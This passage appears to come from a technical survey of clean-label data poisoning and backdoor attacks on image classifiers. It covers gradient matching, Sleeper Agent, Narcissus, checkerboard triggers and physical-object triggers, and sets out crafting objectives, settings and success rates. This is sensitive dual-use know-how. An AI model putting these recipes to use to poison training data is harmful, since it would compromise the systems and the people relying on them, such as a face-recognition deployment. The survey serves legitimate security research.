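
Geiping and colleagues propose gradient matching as a replacement. The attack imitates the effect of a mislabelled target in the training set, whose gradient would push the weights towards fitting the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can instead alter correctly labelled frog images until their gradients point the same way.

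Let a = ∇L_adv(θ) be the gradient of the attacker's loss and g = ∇L_train(θ) the gradient the victim follows. One training step moves the weights from θ to θ − αg. For a small step,

> L_adv(θ − αg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α a·g = L_adv(θ) − α‖a‖‖g‖cos γ,

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker's loss falls whenever this angle is less than 90 degrees, even though the victim is only minimising the training loss.

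For example, a network might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and a gradient of the attacker's loss a = (3, 4). If the clean pictures contribute a training gradient g of (−0.2, −0.1), then a·g is −1.0 and the step raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1. If poisons contribute another (0.3, 0.2), g becomes (0.1, 0.1), a·g becomes 0.7, and the step lowers the loss by about 0.07. The poisons only have to outweigh the clean data along the direction of a, which is the one that matters for the target.

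The approximation ignores curvature. Suppose the gradient of L_adv changes by at most C per unit of distance in weight space. Then

> L_adv(θ − αg) ≤ L_adv(θ) − α‖a‖‖g‖cos γ + ½Cα²‖g‖²,

so the attacker's loss is certain to fall if α is smaller than 2‖a‖cos γ / (C‖g‖). Geiping and colleagues use an inequality of this type to prove a result about the whole of training. If the steps are small enough and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. (Their main text prints the ratio of the two gradient lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it the right way round.) A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss, so the theorem explains why the attack can work without promising that it will.

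### Making the poisons

The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its weights θ fixed, and has to:

> The attacker chooses the changes δᵢ to minimise 1 − cos( ∇L(F(t; θ), "frog"), Σᵢ ∇L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), "frog") ),
>
> where the sum runs over the poisons and no δᵢ changes any pixel by more than ε.

The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the last feature layer. The calculation includes no training examples other than the poisons. The attack is mathematically close to a one-step MetaPoison, because unrolling a single step and ignoring curvature leaves exactly the term −α a·g.

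The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, which vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the Euclidean distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%. On very narrow versions of the network, the Euclidean distance worked better.

Two further techniques make the poisons more reliable. With restarts, the attacker runs the whole optimization eight times from random starting changes and keeps the set with the best alignment. The attacker can also account for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping pictures during training. To do this, the attacker applies the same kind of random shifts and flips to the poisons in each of 250 rounds and differentiates through them. At a bound of 16/255 and a budget of 1%, the attack succeeded every time against victims who didn't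 augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who did. When the attacker augmented too, success rose to 91%. Using several surrogates also helps, but Geiping and colleagues found that it takes a lot of computation for a modest improvement.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To compare objectives fairly, Geiping and colleagues put feature collision and Bullseye Polytope into their own framework, with the same augmentation and a single surrogate, and ran MetaPoison from its original code. All victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%:

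| Objective | Six-layer network, bound 32/255 | ResNet-18, bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% (at 16/255) | 43% |

Each figure is an average over ten targets with eight victims each. The standard errors are as high as 13 percentage points, but the gap on ResNet-18 is far too large to be noise. The feature-based attacks did surprisingly well on the shallow network, so their failure against victims trained from scratch seems to depend on the network's depth. MetaPoison was at some disadvantage because its designers had tuned it for a bound of 8/255 with a colour shift.

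Gradient matching was also fast enough for the full ImageNet dataset of over a million images. An attacker can use a public pretrained network as the surrogate, and making the poisons took less than four hours of processor time. Poisoning 0.05% of the training images with a bound of 8/255 succeeded for eight of ten targets, each tested on one ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Against Google's AutoML service, with a looser bound of 32/255, the attacker's chosen label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. MetaPoison had succeeded against the same service in over 15% of runs on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

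Researchers still use gradient matching as a standard attack. Han and colleagues chose it as one of three representative clean-label attacks in 2026. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured its average success rate at 79% over 900 combinations of target and base class on CIFAR-10 in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026).

### A version with ordinary gradients only

To improve a poison, gradient matching needs to know how each pixel affects a gradient, which is a second derivative. An attack published in 2021 estimates it from two first derivatives. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, begin with the small weight change the attacker would like to see, from θ to θ̃ = θ − αa. They then compute the gradient of the poisons' training loss with respect to the pixels, once at each set of weights, and move the pixels in the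 direction

> ∇ₓL_train(θ) − ∇ₓL_train(θ̃).

This makes the poisons fit their labels better at θ̃ than at θ, so training on them pushes the victim's parameters toward θ̃. Zheng and Li prove that, for small α, the direction approximates the second derivative multiplied by a. This is also the direction in pixel space that increases a·g fastest, so the method and gradient matching are different ways to increase the same quantity.

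On ResNet-20 with 500 poisons, a crafting step took 48 seconds per surrogate, compared with 95 for MetaPoison. Zheng and Li did not compare their attack's speed with that of gradient matching. When the attacker knew the victim's network design, 88 of 90 retrained networks classified the target bird as a dog. When the victim used a different design, the attack succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time, depending on the surrogate.

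These figures need some discounting because the 90 networks cover only three targets per design, with ten training runs for each, and some targets are much easier than others. The poisons also contained a 10% overlay of the target, which can change a pixel by 25 steps before the optimization begins. However, Zheng and Li tightened MetaPoison's colour limit after finding that the original could allow a dog to turn green.

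They also applied the method to network traffic, turning each packet into a small grey image with one pixel per byte. In eight of ten traffic classes, the attack changed the prediction for all ten target packets in every run. But the attack could alter each byte by up to 30% of its range, and a real packet might no longer work after such a change.

### Matching size as well as direction

All of these attacks optimize for a particular picture of the target. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that gradient matching with one photograph of a car worked mainly on views from similar angles. They attribute this to the use of cosine similarity, which compares the gradients' directions but ignores their size. A correctly labelled frog image already fits its label, so its gradient is small, and the objective does nothing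 to enlarge it. A target with the wrong label has a large gradient. The poisons' gradients can therefore point in exactly the right direction and still be too small to overcome the effect of the clean data.

The squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients takes length into account. If g is now the poisons' average gradient, the distance is

> ‖a − g‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖g‖² − 2‖a‖‖g‖cos γ.

Suppose ‖a‖ is 10 and the cosine is fixed at 0.8. Poison gradients of length 1, 4 and 8 then give squared distances of 85, 52 and 36. Minimising the distance therefore lengthens the poisons' gradient up to 8, where each training step lowers the attacker's loss eight times as much as at length 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantage extends to other pictures whose gradients are close enough to the target's, which may include pictures of the same car from another side. Their preferred objective multiplies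 the squared distance by 1 − cos γ, so it depends on both direction and size. They also retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times during crafting, a step taken from the trigger attack Sleeper Agent.

For the test, they used 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full turn. The attacker saw ten photographs of a car and had to get the others misclassified. The victims trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16/255:

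| Victim | Cosine only | Euclidean distance only | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 68% | 82% |

The product beats the cosine by an average of 19 percentage points, but more than half of that comes from the small network. On the other three networks, the average gain is about 11 points. Size evidently helps when combined with direction, but it can't reliably replace it. The Euclidean distance alone does nearly as well as the product here, but on a 100-class subset of ImageNet its success rate is 17%, against 48% for the cosine and 56% for the product.

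A less demanding approach, applying random crops and flips to the attacker's photographs of the car, lowered the success rate, presumably because a shifted picture of a car's front gives no information about its back.

### Where these attacks break down

#### The wrong surrogate

Xu and colleagues note that these attacks perform much worse when the attacker has to rely on surrogate networks. How much worse depends on the designs of the surrogate and the victim's network. In a benchmark with a bound of 8/255, gradient-matching poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s and 36% of the time against MobileNet-V2, but only 8% against VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 rate to 35% by using six surrogates, two of each design. Using several surrogates helps only if at least one resembles the victim's network.

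Studies disagree on which single surrogate is best. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on ResNet-20 succeeded 85% of the time against VGG13, while poisons made on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time against ResNet-20. ResNet-20 was also the best surrogate in Zheng and Li's tests. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, with poisons made on VGG11 averaging 72% success against three other designs and those made on ResNet-18 averaging only 23%. The studies differ in objective, network versions and targets, and any of these might explain the conflict.

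Success also depends on training settings. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attacks prepared with data augmentation succeeded 90% of the time when the victim also used it, but 34% when the victim didn't. Attacks prepared without it succeeded 63% of the time against victims who used augmentation and 79% against those who didn't, so leaving it out is safer when the attacker doesn't know what the victim will do. The exact training data matters less. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of the victim's data, including about half of the poisons, and all five attacks still worked.

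#### Weights that move away

The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim's weights start somewhere else and keep changing, so the alignment may not last. Geiping and colleagues measured it throughout the training of a ResNet-18. With poisons in the data, the average cosine similarity between each batch's gradient and the attacker's stayed positive. Without poisons, it became negative after an early phase. So alignment carries over between sets of weights, at least when the network design is the same.

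In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to make gradient matching carry over more reliably to the victim's model. Before computing the target's gradient, they move the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest. They then craft the poisons to match the gradient at these new weights, where the attack does badly. They report that this strengthens gradient matching when the victim retrains with different settings or a different network design, and that it takes less computation than using a large set of surrogates.

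A more radical approach is to differentiate through the entire training run, which *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made practical for small networks. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the method cut a network's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The attack was not clean-label, because it did not tightly limit pixel changes and could also alter labels. But the paper describes reducing overall accuracy as strictly harder than changing the prediction on a chosen example. The calculation works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on the trained network, so the attacker has to modify the simulated training, for instance by replacing one type of pooling layer with another. When the victim trained in the standard way, the same poisons still cut accuracy from 93% to 83%.

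#### Several targets at once

An attacker can aim one set of poisons at several targets by matching the targets' combined gradient, but unrelated pictures need different weight changes. With a poison budget of 1% of the data, Geiping and colleagues' success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. A larger budget made up only part of the loss. Four targets with a 4% budget reached 65%, and six targets with 6% reached 31%, though the number of poisons per target was the same as in the single-target case. Raising the budget for four targets from 4% to 6% lowered the success rate to 46%. Most of this conflict is absent for Chen and colleagues' cars because all the photographs show the same object.

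### How these papers pick their bases

None of these attacks chooses base images by how strong a poison they would make. Huang and colleagues take the first images of the base class in dataset order, so every target in a class pair shares the same bases. Geiping and colleagues draw them at random from the base class. Neither Zheng and Li nor Chen and colleagues describe a rule. The metagradient paper replaces the first 1,000 images of a shuffled training set. It notes in a footnote that an attacker could also choose which images to poison, but keeps them fixed for simplicity.

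The published success rates are therefore averages over arbitrary bases, which makes the effect of the bases hard to isolate. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, the target, the pair of classes and the bases all change from one test case to the next. Using the same cases for every method makes the comparison between methods fair, but if one case succeeds and another fails, any of the three changes could be the reason.

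The dataset also affects how much choice the attacker has. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is only a tenth of the base class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% is about half of the base class and 0.1% is nearly all of it. In the larger ImageNet experiments, the attacker altered practically every Labrador, so choosing better ones would have made almost no difference.

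## Correctly labelled poisons that plant a trigger

The gradient attacks change the prediction on one chosen picture, or on several pictures of one object. A trigger attack has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. When the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, the network tends to learn from the pictured object, such as a frog, and ignore the trigger. Attackers have dealt with this by making the object harder to recognise, by designing a trigger that is easier to learn, or by keeping the trigger out of the training data.

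### Why the network ignores the trigger

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried the obvious attack on CIFAR-10, putting a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern in the corner of some pictures of one class and leaving their labels unchanged. Even when they altered 1,250 of the class's 5,000 pictures, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. When they put the pattern on randomly chosen pictures and changed the labels, about 75 pictures were enough.

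The loss function explains much of the difference. The standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the picture's label. Its derivative with respect to that label's score is p − 1, so training on a picture strengthens whatever raises the score, including the trigger, in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is 0.01 for a patched frog that the network already gives a 99% probability of being a frog, and 0.99 for a patched airplane labelled "frog" that it gives a 1% probability. Early in training p is low for real frogs too, but then the network learns what frogs look like from all 5,000 of them and learns the patch only from the poisons.

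In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a patch attack with only 25 altered pictures. It succeeded 88% of the time with wrong labels and 2.6% of the time with correct ones. Correctly labelled patches passed 90% once they covered 70% of the class, but accuracy on ordinary pictures of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, which a careful victim would notice. When Turner and colleagues altered the whole class, the network could no longer recognise it without the pattern. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, say the attacker needs a trigger that is sufficient for the base label but not necessary.

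Triggers that differ from picture to picture are even harder to learn. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested one that warps each picture slightly and one that adds a faint pattern computed for each picture. Neither reached a 3% success rate, even with 80% of the base class poisoned. The researchers suggest changing something meaningful instead, such as a person's hairstyle, because such a large change doesn't look suspicious. They also showed how robust the competing features are. After they added adversarial noise of up to 16/255 to every training picture, a ResNet-18 still classified 65% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 80% without the noise.

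### What the success rate counts

Turner and colleagues measure success on triggered test pictures from every class except the base class. Some later attacks are tested only on triggered pictures from one source class, which is an easier task.

Neither version is comparable with the success rate of a triggerless attack. A 50% rate for a triggerless attack means that half of the attempts changed the one prediction the attacker was targeting. For a backdoor, it could mean that every trained network misclassifies half of the triggered pictures, or that half of the networks misclassify all of them and the others none. Testing one network on a thousand triggered pictures measures its rate precisely but provides little information about other networks or other pairs of classes.

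The attacker can also make the trigger stronger in the test picture than in the poisons. A large patch may hide part of the object, so a fair test has to include running the same triggered pictures through a network trained on clean data. Sleeper Agent's 85% on CIFAR-10 and gradient matching's 90% therefore don't show which attack is stronger.

### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues made the object harder to recognise before adding the pattern. Their more successful method turns each base b into an adversarial example. With the weights θ of a surrogate, the attacker has to:

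> choose the picture x that maximises L( F(x; θ), "frog" ),
>
> where ‖x − b‖ is at most ε.

The attacker takes 100 gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the picture back within the limit after each one, then adds the trigger and keeps the label "frog". The surrogate is an adversarially trained network because large changes computed on such a network tend to look more natural. Turner and colleagues capped the total change at a Euclidean length of 300. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value shifts by about 5 intensity levels, but the change can also be concentrated in a few places.

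Their other method uses a generative network G, which turns short lists of numbers into pictures. The attacker finds a list z₁ that G turns into something close to the frog, and a list z₂ that it turns into something close to a picture from another class, such as a horse. The base then becomes G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂). With τ at 0.2, the picture moves a fifth of the way towards the horse and still looks like a frog.

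With adversarial changes, 75 poisons gave success rates above 50% for half of the classes. The generated pictures were also hard to classify but worked less well. Turner and colleagues suggest that they were too blurry. A network can learn to follow the trigger when a picture contains little else, but that association is weak and fails when the trigger appears on a sharp picture of an airplane. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, so the trigger already has to outweigh strong evidence during training. A little random noise also helped the attack, but a lot hurt it, so making a picture harder to recognise does not always make it a better poison.

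Turner and colleagues also checked whether the network relied on the trigger. Throughout training, its loss on the poisons was about as low as on clean pictures, or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same poisons, the loss stayed high, so the network had learned to label them from the trigger rather than the object.

Random cropping and flipping during training made a pattern in one corner almost useless. Placing copies in all four corners solved this, and the attack then worked better with augmentation than without it. A fainter pattern, which changed pixel values by only 16 steps, needed at least 300 poisons. But when it succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the full-strength pattern at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

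### Making the trigger easier to learn

#### Waves and ramps

Barni and colleagues left the object alone and spread a fixed signal over the whole picture. For handwritten digits they used a ramp, which brightens the picture gradually from left to right. For traffic signs they used a wave:

> ramp: v(i, j) = Δj/m  wave: v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πfj/m)

Here i and j are the row and column, m is the number of columns, Δ is the strength and f is the number of waves across the picture. The attacker needs no surrogate, only some pictures from the base class to add v to.

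On the digits, with 30% of the base class poisoned at a strength of 30, 49% to 73% of triggered digits received the base label, depending on the class. Doubling the strength at test time raised this to 77% to 88%. On traffic signs, with 20% of the class poisoned, the rates were 26% to 73% at the weakest test strength and 78% to 93% at the strongest. These last figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven classes it fooled most often. Barni and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs about ten times as many poisons as attacks that use wrong labels.

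They chose the ramp because a slight gradient stands out against the digits' plain dark background. On the busier traffic signs, the ramp had little effect on the network. A good trigger therefore differs from the variation already present in the pictures.

#### The checkerboard

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, turned that idea into a formula. Suppose natural pictures vary with covariance Σ, and the trigger adds αδ to every picture, where α is its strength and δ its pattern. Measured along a direction w, the separation between clean and triggered pictures is the squared shift divided by the total variance:

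> α²(w·δ)² / (2wᵀΣw).

With the best choice of w, this equals ½α²δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so the same shift gives a much larger separation in a direction in which pictures vary little. If overall brightness has a standard deviation of 50 steps, a shift of 10 steps gives a separation of 100/5,000, or 0.02. In a direction with a standard deviation of 2 steps, the same shift gives 100/8, or 12.5.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Yang and colleagues use this to replace Σ⁻¹ with a simple model of smoothness and restrict the pattern to be the same in all three colour channels. The attacker then has to:

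> choose values gᵢ between −1 and 1 to maximise λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,
>
> where the first sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive.

Each squared difference reaches its maximum of 4 when one pixel is 1 and its neighbour is −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every adjacent pair, so it is the best pattern for any positive λ and β. The attacker randomly chooses some bases, adds α to their "white" pixels and subtracts α from their "black" pixels.

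On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 95.7% on pictures from all other classes, using 20 poisons with a perturbation bound of 10/255. With a single poison, the rate was 74%. The same trigger fooled a network trained on clean data at most about 5% of the time, so the effect comes from the poisoning. Larger pictures were harder to attack. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the attack reached 84% with a bound of 16/255, but it needed 520 poisons, or 40% of the base class. Against a small vision transformer, a different type of network, the attack reached only 36% with 20 poisons on CIFAR-10.

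The formula is better at identifying patterns that might work than at predicting how well they will work. It gives horizontal and vertical stripes the same score, but in training they succeeded 58% and 84% of the time, respectively. When Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from real pictures, the resulting pattern succeeded 93% of the time with the restriction on colour but only 10% without it. Blurring also reduced the success rate of the fine checks on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, until the attacker switched to coarser checks and used more poisons.

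On CIFAR-10, this attack already succeeds almost every time with 20 random frog images, so choosing better ones could hardly improve it. The choice of base images can matter more when the trigger is weaker or the dataset is harder.

#### A trigger made from the base class

Narcissus, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, optimizes the trigger so that it contains features of the base class itself. The attacker has to:

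The attacker chooses one trigger δ to minimise Σ L( F(x + δ; θ), "frog" ), where the sum is over the available frog pictures x and no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

To get the surrogate's weights θ, the attacker trains a network on related public pictures, which need not include any of the victim's classes, and then fine-tunes it for five epochs on pictures of the base class. The attacker optimizes δ for 1,000 steps, adds it to a few randomly chosen bases, and triples the strength of δ at test time. Unlike label-consistent attacks, this attack requires no pictures from the victim's other classes, so someone who supplies only their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset could carry it out.

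Zeng and colleagues used a bound of 16/255 in the poisons, which the tripling raised to 48/255 at test time:

| Dataset | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% |

The design of the surrogate mattered less than it did for gradient matching. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim, the lowest success rate was 82%, and the most accurate surrogate produced the best triggers even for victims of a different design. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger pointing towards the inside of the base class, which makes it depend little on a particular network's decision boundaries.

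This is almost the reverse of Turner and colleagues' method, because the trigger makes a frog easier to recognise as a frog. By the argument from the loss, the network should learn little from such a picture. One possible explanation is that the network learns the trigger as one more feature of frogs, so the trigger doesn't have to compete. But the result seems to depend on conditions that favour the attacker. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate below 1% for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons, a bound of 10/255 and no strengthening of the trigger at test time.

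### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

#### Matching the features of triggered pictures

All the poisons so far contain the trigger, so a victim who studies them might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted feature collision to avoid this. If s̃ is an airplane with a patch pasted on it, b a frog and f the feature extractor, the attacker has to:

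> choose the poison p to minimise ‖f(p) − f(s̃)‖²,
>
> where no pixel of p differs from b by more than ε.

As in feature collision, training on the poison moves the decision boundary, here past the patched airplanes. Ordinary airplanes in the training set keep the boundary from also moving past airplanes without the patch.

A poison made from a single airplane would work only for that airplane with the patch in that position. The attacker therefore draws a new set of airplanes in every round, pastes the patch at random positions, and pairs each patched airplane with the nearest unpaired poison in feature space. One gradient step then moves every poison towards its paired airplane. The poisons gradually spread over the region of feature space that patched airplanes occupy.

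Saha and colleagues tested this with a frozen extractor on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. With 100 poisons among 800 clean pictures of the base class, accuracy on patched source pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. They report accuracy instead of a success rate, but with only two classes every error is a success for the attacker, so the success rate was about 56%. With 20 classes and 400 poisons, the rate was 69% for one source class, but only 31% when the patch had to work on pictures from any class.

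Saha and colleagues made 400 poisons and kept the 100 with the lowest loss. This is a way of selecting bases, though only after altering them. Saha and colleagues don't compare the result with 100 poisons picked at random.

Like feature collision, the attack depends on a fixed feature space. When the victim retrained three layers instead of only the last, accuracy on patched pictures rose from 50% to 65%. Later tests found that the attack succeeded about 4% of the time against networks trained from scratch.

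#### Matching the gradient for a whole source class

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, replaced feature collision with gradient matching to attack networks trained from scratch. The objective is still 1 − cos γ, but the attacker's loss is now an average over many patched pictures:

> L_adv(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ L( F(s̃ₖ; θ), "frog" ),
>
> where s̃₁ to s̃ₖ are K training pictures of airplanes with the patch pasted on.

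Geiping and colleagues had found that one set of poisons could not work well for several unrelated targets. Patched airplanes share a class and a patch, so presumably a similar weight change works for all of them.

The other important addition is retraining the surrogate network while the poisons are being optimized. Poisons made on a network trained with clean data are tailored to that network, but the victim's network learns from the poisons. Souri and colleagues therefore pause the 250 optimization steps four times, at even intervals, to retrain the surrogate on the current poisons, so that later steps use gradients from the new weights.

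On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1% of the data) and a bound of 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the base label to 85.27% of patched source pictures. Accuracy on unpatched pictures barely changed. Without retraining, the rate was 63%, and choosing bases with large gradients contributed about as much as retraining. The full attack succeeded 25% of the time with 50 poisons, and 37% with a bound of 8/255. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the pictures gave a rate of 44%, twice the rate without retraining.

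Success rates varied widely between pairs of classes around these averages. Souri and colleagues report that some attacks fooled the network on almost every patched picture while others did poorly, partly because some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even with a patch on it. The attack was also weaker against network designs other than the one used to make the poisons. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 32% of the time against VGG11 and 29% against MobileNet-V2.

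The bases can come from classes other than frogs. When Souri and colleagues drew them from all ten classes, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned and 67% of the time with 3%. So a poison can help plant the trigger even if neither its content nor its label is related to the label the attacker wants.

#### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker standing in front of a camera cannot use a digital patch as a trigger. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects instead, including sunglasses, a tennis ball and a phone. In the paper's example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and a face-recognition system identifies the employee as the company's chief executive.

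The obvious clean-label method, adding correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive in the sunglasses, never succeeded in Dao and colleagues' tests. An attacker who controlled the labels would add photographs of the employee in the sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive. Dao and colleagues alter ordinary photographs of the chief executive so that training on them has a similar effect to training on those mislabelled photographs. They tried three ways of measuring the similarity.

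Parameter matching compares the weights after training. Starting from the same weights θₜ, the attacker trains one copy of the surrogate for m steps on the mislabelled photographs, reaching θ\*ₜ₊ₘ, and another for a single step on the poisons, reaching θₜ₊₁. The poisons have to minimise

> ‖θ\*ₜ₊ₘ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖θ\*ₜ₊ₘ − θₜ‖².

Much like Sleeper Agent, gradient matching minimises 1 − cos γ, where γ is the angle between the gradients of the triggered photographs and the poisons. Feature matching minimises the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two sets. This resembles Bullseye Polytope, but with a collection of photographs in place of one target.

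In all three variants the attacker retrains the surrogate repeatedly and can draw on weights from different stages of its training. Dao and colleagues altered 10% of the base class, or about 30 photographs, with a bound of 16/255:

| Trigger and victim's training | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Mislabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, frozen extractor | 89% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
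| Sunglasses, fine-tuning | 66% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Tennis ball, frozen extractor | 94% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Tennis ball, fine-tuning | 27% | 75% | 59% | 73% |
| Phone, frozen extractor | 85% | 87% | 88% | 78% |
| Phone, fine-tuning | 2% | 62% | 32% | 56% |

Fine-tuned networks were harder to fool with a tennis ball or phone than with sunglasses, probably because sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, whereas the other objects can appear anywhere and at any size. Gradient matching held up best, and even beat the mislabelled photographs in several rows of the results table. Dao and colleagues take this as evidence that their poisons make the network learn general features of the object instead of memorising examples.

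That comparison is not quite even, because the clean-label attack used half of all the triggered photographs to make its poisons, while the mislabelled attack could add only a few dozen. The test set included every triggered photograph, even those used to make the poisons, so the rates probably overstate success on new ones. Each trigger was tested on only one pair of classes.

The attacker also needs to know what kind of network the victim will use. With twice as many poisons, gradient matching on a ResNet-18 succeeded 82% of the time when the victim used the same design, but less than 1% of the time against three other designs. Poisons made using all four designs succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time against three of them and 37% of the time against the fourth, a small transformer.

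## Why one base makes a stronger poison than another

Most of these attacks choose their bases at random or in dataset order. But in any attack, a poison affects the victim's network only through the training steps that include it. How far one of these steps moves the prediction on the target depends on how poorly the network fits the poison and how much the poison has in common with the target. A linear classifier is enough to show why.

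### One training step

Suppose a classifier has a frozen feature extractor f and a last layer that gives a picture x the score s(x) = w·f(x). We omit the constant term for simplicity. A positive score means "frog" and a negative one "airplane". The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns scores into probabilities, so the classifier gives a picture with score s a probability σ(s) of being a frog and σ(−s) of being an airplane.

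Now the victim trains on a poison p that has the label "frog" and the score s. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient with respect to w is −σ(−s) f(p). A training step of size η therefore changes the weights from w to w + η σ(−s) f(p), and the target's score rises by

> η · σ(−s) · f(p)·f(t).

The factor σ(−s), called the residual, is the probability the classifier still gives to the wrong class. It is close to 0 once the classifier has learned the poison. The inner product f(p)·f(t) is large when the poison and the target share strong features.

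Three bases with invented numbers illustrate how the factors combine:

| Base | Score s | Residual σ(−s) | Inner product with target | Rise in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, similar to the target | 4 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.036η |
| Hard, similar to the target | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0η |
| Hard, unlike the target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1η |

The hard, similar base moves the target about 28 times as far as the easy one. A hard base that shares little with the target moves it only a tenth as far as the hard, similar base does, so neither hardness nor similarity is enough alone. Making a base extremely hard adds little. Lowering its score from 4 to 0 multiplies the residual by 28, but lowering the score further can at most double the residual, because a probability can't exceed 1.

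With more than two classes, it also matters which class the network confuses the base with. The standard loss raises the frog score in proportion to 1 − p_frog and lowers the airplane score in proportion to p_airplane, where p_frog and p_airplane are the probabilities the network gives the poison. The target's frog score therefore gains on its airplane score by

> η · (1 − p_frog + p_airplane) · f(p)·f(t).

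The bracket is 1 for a frog that the network classifies as an airplane half the time, and 0.5 for one that it classifies as a cat half the time. The airplane-like frog probably also has the larger inner product with an airplane.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that, for any network, a small training step on one example lowers the loss on another by about the step size η times the inner product of their loss gradients. They checked this on a small network for handwritten digits, where the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

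How far the target's score has to rise depends on the target and the base class. Xu and colleagues measure this as the smallest single step that changes the prediction when the model is trained on the target itself with the wrong label.

### From one step to a whole training run

Garima and colleagues add up the effects of all the steps that use an example. In the linear case, every step on the poison moves the weights along f(p), so the poison's score and the target's rise in a fixed proportion:

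> rise in s(t) = rise in s(p) × f(p)·f(t) / ‖f(p)‖².

Suppose ‖f(p)‖² is 4 and the inner product is 2, so the target rises half as far as the poison. A hard base that rises from 0 to 4 lifts the target by 2. Over the same number of small steps, an easy base rises from 4 to about 4.7 and lifts the target by about 0.36. The hard base is still better, but by a factor of less than 6 instead of 28, because it becomes easier as the network learns it.

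The best bases should therefore be those that stay hard. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that supports this. If training includes a penalty λ on the squared size of the last layer's weights and runs until the gradient is zero, the target's score is a sum over all n training examples. With logistic loss, it becomes

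> s(t) = (1/2λn) Σᵢ yᵢ σ(−yᵢsᵢ) f(xᵢ)·f(t),

where yᵢ is +1 for frogs and −1 for airplanes. Each example again contributes its residual times its inner product with the target, and Yeh and colleagues point out that both must be large for the contribution to matter. But these are the residuals at the end of training. The penalty keeps shrinking the weights, so the effect of early steps fades, and a base that the network has since learned well no longer contributes much. This may be why Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, got better results by counting how often a network forgot each base during training than by measuring its loss.

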